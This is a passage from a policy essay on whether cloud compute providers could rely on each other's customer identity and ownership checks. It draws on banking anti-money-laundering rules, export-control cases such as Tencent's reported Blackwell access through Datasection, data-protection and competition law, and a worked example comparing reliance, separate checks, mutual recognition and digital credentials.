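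Megaspeed's own history would be easier to miss, because a check of current owners need not record former ones. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. National Law Review notes that the November rule's ownership questions are partly meant to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", which suggests that checking current shareholders may not be enough.

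Tencent's case is the hardest for an identity check. The Chinese technology group gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Tokyo cloud company, without breaking the rules then in force, according to OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025). Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny this, Asianet Newsable reports. A report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says the contracts, worth more than $1.2 billion, ran through a third-party partner.

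If that is right, and Tencent doesn't own the partner, Datasection could have identified every one of the partner's shareholders without finding Tencent. It would have had to ask whom the partner was renting the chips for. If the partner lied, the best evidence would probably be Datasection's own records of where its users logged in from, which no other provider could have supplied when the account opened.

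Identity checks would have made more difference in an earlier case. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal described brokers who helped Chinese companies rent servers abroad and hid their identities, with payments in Bitcoin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution*. Requiring a verified company name and payment from a bank account in that name would have stopped the simplest version of this. But a broker could still have signed in its own name, leaving the provider with the same problem as Datasection.

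None of these reports describes a company that got its chips with forged ownership papers. But journalists traced these deals through company registers, internal documents and people who knew about them. A company that deceived its provider completely would have been much harder to find.

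## What a reliance rule for cloud providers would have to contain

A law that let one cloud provider rely on another's customer check would first have to distinguish reliance from resale, dealings within a corporate group and the use of contractors. It would then have to settle which firms a provider may rely on, what those firms must hand over and how fast, which countries qualify, who is liable for mistakes, and which checks each provider must always make itself. Banking law answers each of these questions, but several of the answers need changing for cloud providers, because a customer can start a server within minutes, the largest providers compete with their customers, and hardly any authority supervises how providers check customers.

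### Which dealings count as reliance

Suppose France, Japan and the United States all require large providers to check their customers. The Rotterdam translation software company's American provider has traced the company's ownership to the two siblings. If the company opens an account with an unrelated French provider, the French provider has its own duty to check it. The American provider made its check under its own procedures and for its own purposes, so the French provider's use of that check would be reliance in the banking sense.

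If the company instead bought the American provider's capacity through a reseller in Brussels, the provider's customer would be the reseller, much as a correspondent bank's customer is the foreign bank. The provider would have to assess how the reseller checks its customers, but it would not need a file on each one.

A compute rule shouldn't copy correspondent banking in full, because a reseller could then hide one very large customer among many small ones. The provider should have to identify any end customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To notice when a customer passes that amount, the provider needs a contract requiring the reseller to keep each customer's machines in a separate account. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect the American remote-access rule of November 2026 to force similar changes, since existing contracts may not let data centres see who their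 customers' customers are. If the Rotterdam company signs a contract with the provider as well as the reseller, the provider has its own duty to check the company. It could then rely on the reseller's check, provided the reseller was supervised.

If the French provider is a subsidiary of the American one, the FATF's exception for financial groups is the closest model. A supervisor could then waive the separate agreement on documents, but it should still sample the customer files, given Standard Chartered's failures in the Emirates.

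Group membership is not always clear. For example, a French company may run an American provider's software under licence but have different owners. For businesses covered by anti-money-laundering law, draft EU standards from April 2026 extend group-wide requirements to networks, partnerships and franchises that share ownership, management or compliance control (Ashurst, 2026). Under that test, the French company would be part of the group if the American provider controlled its compliance work, but using the same software would not be enough.

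Often the customer has no second account. If the Rotterdam company uses its American account to start servers in that provider's Paris data centre, it remains the customer of one provider, which doesn't need to rely on another provider's checks. The law must still specify whether the company that signs the contract or the one that runs the data centre has to check the customer. The American remote-access rule is tied to the chips, so whoever operates the Paris site needs to know about the customer even if another company in the group signed the contract.

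The French provider might also hire a verification company to compare the director's face with her passport. This is outsourcing, even if the same contractor checked the same director for the American provider last month. The contractor has no supervisor and no customer relationship with her, so the French provider cannot rely on its old result. The French provider can have the contractor repeat the check, which should cost little, or rely on the American provider, which commissioned the first check.

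### Which firms a provider may rely on

The FATF allows reliance only on firms that are regulated and supervised for their own customer checks. Cloud providers today would have almost nobody to rely on under that condition, so a government has to appoint a supervisor before it can sensibly permit reliance.

If the law covers only providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, as Egan and Heim proposed, the supervisor need not be large. The EU is setting up supervision on a similar scale in finance. From 2028, its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise up to 40 higher-risk financial institutions or groups that operate across borders, according to Arthur Cox. A compute supervisor with 40 providers could inspect each one every year.

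Export licences are a possible stopgap, because they can bind a company whose own country has no suitable law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which concerns chip exports to China, requires the recipient to run rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. But an agency that reviews a data centre's procedure before the chips ship has not committed to sampling its files later.

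A compute rule could also accept checks by banks. The Rotterdam company has an account in Frankfurt, where the bank has already traced the siblings under a law that a supervisor enforces. A French cloud provider could use that check without waiting for any country to supervise American cloud companies. The provider would still have to find out what the check left out, such as where a parent company has its headquarters. Getting the bank to help would be harder, because the bank would take on extra work and perhaps the risk of a claim for damages, so the provider would probably have to pay it.

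Whichever firms qualify, they should have made the check themselves, so that a chain of reliance cannot hide a weak one.

These requirements could be unfair to small providers. If a provider has too few chips to fall under the law, no supervisor will inspect its customer checks and no other provider may rely on them, while almost any provider may rely on the largest companies' checks. The law could let small providers volunteer for supervision, but the supervisor would then need more staff.

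### What the file must contain, and when it must arrive

Banks must have the customer's details at once, but AMLA's draft guidelines allow up to five working days for copies of the evidence. A cloud customer can do a good deal in that time. If the French provider gave the Rotterdam company 15,000 H100 chips on a Monday and the documents arrived the following Monday, the company could have performed:

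15,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.34 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is only 3 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations in the revoked US order, so five working days is fast enough for a law about training very large models. It is far too slow for a law about hackers, who may need a few servers for an afternoon. It is also too slow for the American remote-access rule, because a restricted company exceeds the rule's limit once it has access to 758 H100s.

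The solution is to expand access as the customer's documents arrive. The French provider could require the names of the company, its directors, its owners and its parent before starting any servers. It could then allow up to 700 H100s immediately and the rest when it receives the passport copies and register extract. Even if the customer turned out to have a Chinese parent, the provider would have stayed below the American limit. This solves the problem of speed, but an evader could still split its computing across capped accounts with several providers. Honest customers should lose little, since a company that wants thousands of chips will usually spend more than a week negotiating the contract.

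The file needs to record where the parent company has its headquarters, where the owners live, which sources the first provider used and when it checked them. A banking file may lack these details. The EU's Article 49 requires the relied-on firm to supply, on request, data from electronic identification as well as ordinary documents, and a compute rule could adopt that wording unchanged.

A compute rule should also require the firm that checked the customer to send updates. Under Article 49, that firm has to answer requests, but it does not have to volunteer that the customer has new owners or that the firm has found a mistake. A duty to pass on such news within a day would be useful when a customer's training run lasts only three months. If the firm suspects a crime, the law has to expressly permit it to share that suspicion, as Singapore's law did for the banks on its Cosmic platform.

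### Sending the file to a competitor

Data-protection law complicates the transfer of files but does not usually forbid it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people, such as the director's passport and the siblings' home addresses, but not the company's registration number. EU law restricts sending personal data out of the EU, but those restrictions don't apply when the French provider relies on the American one, because the file is entering the EU. The French provider still needs a lawful reason to hold the data. The compute law could provide one by requiring it to obtain the file.

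The restrictions do apply when a foreign provider relies on the French one. Japan is a fairly easy case, because the European Commission has decided that Japanese law protects personal data adequately. Without such a decision, the French provider would normally need contractual safeguards and would have to consider whether local law could undermine them. The EU's highest court can also strike such decisions down, as it did in 2015 and 2020 with successive arrangements for sending data to the United States. A provider that had promised an American partner documents within five days could find that it was no longer allowed to send them.

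Some customers will object to having their records sent abroad even where the law allows it. Since 2018 American investigators have been able to demand data that American cloud companies control, wherever the companies store it. A Dutch defence supplier may have chosen a French provider for that reason and won't want its ownership file sent to the United States. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight by providers could affect American companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies.

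To send less data, the first provider could keep the passport scan and give the second the director's name, date of birth and a digital fingerprint of the scan. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the scan. If an investigator later asks for the passport, the fingerprint would prove that the scan is the original one. This works only while the first provider keeps the scan and is allowed to release it.

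The commercial obstacle may be greater. When the French provider asks for the Rotterdam company's file, the American provider learns that its customer is talking to a rival. It could delay its answer and offer the company a discount in the meantime. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI, so the American provider may also learn about a competitor's plans. If it sells translation software, for example, it would learn from the request that a competitor is about to rent 15,000 more chips.

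Competition law also matters because it limits what rivals may tell each other about customers, prices and planned sales. In 2024, competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. Heim and colleagues thought that year that customer checks would have only a limited effect on competition, because they would cover few providers and only customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That is plausible for checks that each provider makes alone, but less reassuring when providers pass files to each other, since in a market with few sellers each one can learn more from a rival's request.

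A compute rule should therefore confine the file to identity and ownership and leave out prices, volumes and purpose. Only compliance staff should see the requests. The rule should also let the customer order the transfer, because reliance in banking is voluntary and a dominant cloud provider that could refuse to share the file probably would. The EU's Data Act already makes cloud providers help customers move their data to a competitor, so an obligation to pass on an identity file would be a modest addition. Providers will object that the law would force them to vouch for a customer to a rival. To address this, the rule could require them to certify only which checks they made and what they found, and let them charge a fee that covers the cost.

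### Testing a financial blacklist on the Emirates

If a reliance rule for cloud providers borrowed the country clause from banking, providers could rely on firms anywhere outside the FATF's lists, including in countries subject to American controls on AI chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, left the FATF's grey list in February 2024. From then on, the rule would have let foreign providers rely on any supervised cloud company in Abu Dhabi, even though most companies there still need an American licence to receive advanced AI chips.

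In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the United Arab Emirates out of two groups of countries that face tighter export controls and into one with more exemptions. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites military cooperation, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the country's own controls on sensitive trade. But the bureau kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for Emirati government agencies and companies the bureau names.

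Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists those companies. Eight are American, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and two are Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. The two Emirati companies will lose their approval in April 2027 unless they have become "U.S. companies" or the bureau approves them again after a separate application. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the remote-access rule of November 2026 kept a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

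Approval does not remove the separate restrictions on how companies use the chips, which now include the limit on remote access. G42 can therefore import the chips without a licence, but it would need one to rent more than the permitted amount to a company with a Chinese parent.

Neither the FATF's list nor the bureau's licences show a relying provider whether a foreign cloud company checks its customers properly, or whether anyone supervises those checks. The FATF examined the country's defences against money laundering, while the bureau considers whether chips might reach prohibited users and also rewards allies. A cloud company in Abu Dhabi could operate in a country with a clean FATF record, hold an American exemption, and still accept forged ownership papers without any supervisor noticing.

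The two systems also treat other countries differently. Bulgaria was on the grey list until October 2026 but is not among the countries whose advanced chip imports need a licence. Singapore was one of the EU's twelve equivalent jurisdictions in 2012, but its data centres now need a licence for these chips unless they belong to an American company that files monthly reports.

A government writing a compute rule should keep its own list of accepted countries, based on whether each one requires the checks, inspects a sample of providers' files and allows the files to be sent abroad, because leaving the decision to providers would give them the same conflict of interest that banks have under EU law. A government list will have some bias too. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries to its licensing list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's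 national security adviser. If reliance followed a list like that, a diplomatic dispute could invalidate hundreds of sound customer files, so the law should at least give providers time to replace them.

### An international body that certifies countries

Governments could instead share the work of assessing one another's rules. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack, 2023) describes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a jurisdiction's AI regulation met agreed standards. The organisation is modelled partly on the FATF and partly on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping. The full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, specifies that it would certify states, not firms or AI projects.

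A few major countries would first agree on minimum standards and a process for checking compliance. A country could fail the check because its rules were too lax or because it didn't enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse to import uncertified countries' goods if they contained AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The standards could require both bans, so each new member would add to the pressure on the countries still outside. The FATF can't order anything comparable, although it uses its black list to ask governments to apply countermeasures.

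With such a certificate, the French and Japanese governments would not need to inspect the same foreign supervisor separately. A country that nobody had examined would have no certificate, so its firms' checks would not count, whereas they may still count under the EU's high-risk list. Access to chips would also give a country that wants data centres a stronger incentive than a bad report would.

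But the certificate that Trager and colleagues propose covers AI regulation generally, from algorithmic bias to long-term security threats. A country might earn it with strict rules for developers even if its supervisor never looked at a cloud provider's customer files. A provider would need separate grades for a country's customer checks and for how well the country supervises them in practice. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so the certificate might show nothing about how a country's data centres treat military customers.

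The trade bans would also make certification more political. Member states and the European Parliament have already fought over the EU's high-risk list, where a listing mainly means deeper checks. Governments would lobby much harder over a decision that could cut off their supply of chips. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell by inspecting a product, such as a washing machine, whether somebody designed it with AI from an uncertified country. A certificate that affected only chip exports and customer checks would be easier to run and would give governments less to fight about.

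### Liability, and the checks that nobody may borrow

The relying provider should remain fully liable for the check, as a relying bank does in Britain and the EU, at least until foreign supervisors commit to pursuing mistakes that mainly harm other countries. Full liability also matters because a provider may discover a false owner too late to limit the harm. If it finds out after a 90-day training run, it can switch off the machines, but the customer may already have copied the finished model elsewhere, whereas a bank may still be able to freeze what remains in the account.

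Full liability will not make providers careful enough if the harm is much larger than the fines they face, as it was in the Solo Group cases. The law therefore can't leave everything to incentives. It has to reserve some checks for the provider that supplies the chips:

- what the customer wants these particular chips for, and whether it will train or run models for someone else
- monitoring of the customer's chips, logins and total use
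- comparison of names with sanctions and export-control lists on the day the account opens, and regularly after that
- the deeper checks on any customer that shows signs of high risk

Banking rules already reserve most of these. The main addition is the question about the customer's own clients, the one that would have mattered in Tencent's reported arrangement with Datasection.

The law could reasonably go further and forbid reliance for very large customers, requiring every provider to make its own check of any customer that plans to use more than, say, 10²⁵ operations. A mistake about such a customer could be extremely serious. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, 15,000 H100s cost about $65 million for 90 days, so even a thorough investigation costing $50,000 would add less than 0.1 per cent.

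The case for reliance is weaker if providers can't use it for their largest customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, only customers near the frontier of AI would need checking, so a reliance rule that excluded the largest customers would apply to almost no one. Reliance is more useful under a broad law like the American proposal of 2024, which would have made providers identify foreign customers of every size. But it is also a poor fit for the smallest customers, because requesting a student's file from another provider could cost more than checking the student's passport. That leaves mid-sized companies, which rent enough computing power to justify a proper ownership check but not enough to make its cost irrelevant.

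### One customer, four ways to check it

Suppose the Rotterdam company wants 2,000 H100s from the French provider for a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $2.9 million. The company would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so reliance would be allowed. The table compares reliance with three alternatives: a separate check by every provider, mutual recognition between governments, and digital credentials that the customer holds.

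| | How the French provider learns about the siblings | What passes between the providers | Who is liable in France for a bad check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | From the American provider's file | Names at once, documents within five working days | The French provider |
| Separate checks | From registers and the company's own papers | Nothing | The French provider |
| Mutual recognition | From the American provider, if the agreement requires it | A confirmation, or the whole file | Whoever the agreement names |
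| Digital credentials | Mostly from registers, as before | Nothing | The French provider |

Under the reliance rule, the company tells its American provider on Monday to release the file. The French provider receives the names and the ownership chart the same day, checks the names against the sanctions lists, and asks what the chips are for and who else will benefit. The company mentions that it licenses its translation model to a publisher in Beijing. The French provider starts 700 chips and holds back the other 1,300 until it has the documents and knows whether the Beijing contract requires an American licence. That last question would have come up under any of the alternatives, because it concerns the company's clients rather than its identity.

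If every provider checks for itself, the French provider asks for the incorporation papers, the director's passport and an account of who owns the Luxembourg holding company. Tracing the siblings may take a few days. EU banks have a right to consult registers of beneficial owners, but a cloud provider is not an obliged entity, so it might have to show a legitimate interest first. A law requiring the check should therefore also grant access to the registers. Separate checks are simple, avoid any exchange between rivals and give the French provider a chance to catch the American one's careless mistakes. The company has to fill in similar forms for each of its three providers, which is a nuisance but hardly a reason to cancel the project when the contract is worth $2.9 million.

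Under mutual recognition, the French provider would not have to judge foreign law itself, just as the EU's 2005 directive spared banks that judgement when they relied on one another within the EU. If France and the United States made a mutual recognition agreement for compute, the French provider would accept the American check because both governments had declared it good enough. The agreement would also have to settle who is liable, since it would be harsh to punish the provider for accepting a check its own government told it to accept.

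But each government must then accept customer checks by the other's weakest provider. Governments also change their policies. The United States published its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would withdraw the rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US government has since applied many of the rule's customer-check requirements country by country or case by case. These arrangements could grow into mutual recognition, but at present they set conditions for receiving American chips and don't oblige an American provider to accept anyone else's check.

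With digital credentials, the company would hold the proof itself. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that stores people's officially verified details and lets them show a business only the ones it needs. The director could prove her name and date of birth to the French provider in about a minute, without sending a copy of her passport. The provider's software would check the issuer's digital signature and whether the credential was still valid.

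A verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) could prove that she may act for the company, which the wallet would not. It is a digitally signed version of the Legal Entity Identifier, and a company can attach credentials to it naming its officers. The French provider would then know, without asking the American one, that a company with this name exists and that this director represents it. A hacker with a stolen credit card and an invented company would fail this check.

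Neither credential would lead the provider to the siblings. The records behind a Legal Entity Identifier may name the parent company that includes the customer in its consolidated accounts (here, possibly the Luxembourg holding company), but not the people who own that parent. Each sibling could use an identity wallet to prove who they are, but not what they own. Criminals can also register a genuine company with a genuine director who takes instructions from somebody else, and every signature on its credentials would be valid.

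Credentials could still make reliance much easier. If the French provider got the director's identity and authority from them, it would need the American provider to send only the ownership chart and its supporting evidence. The American provider would not have to send a passport scan across the Atlantic, and the file it shares with its competitor might shrink to a page or two.
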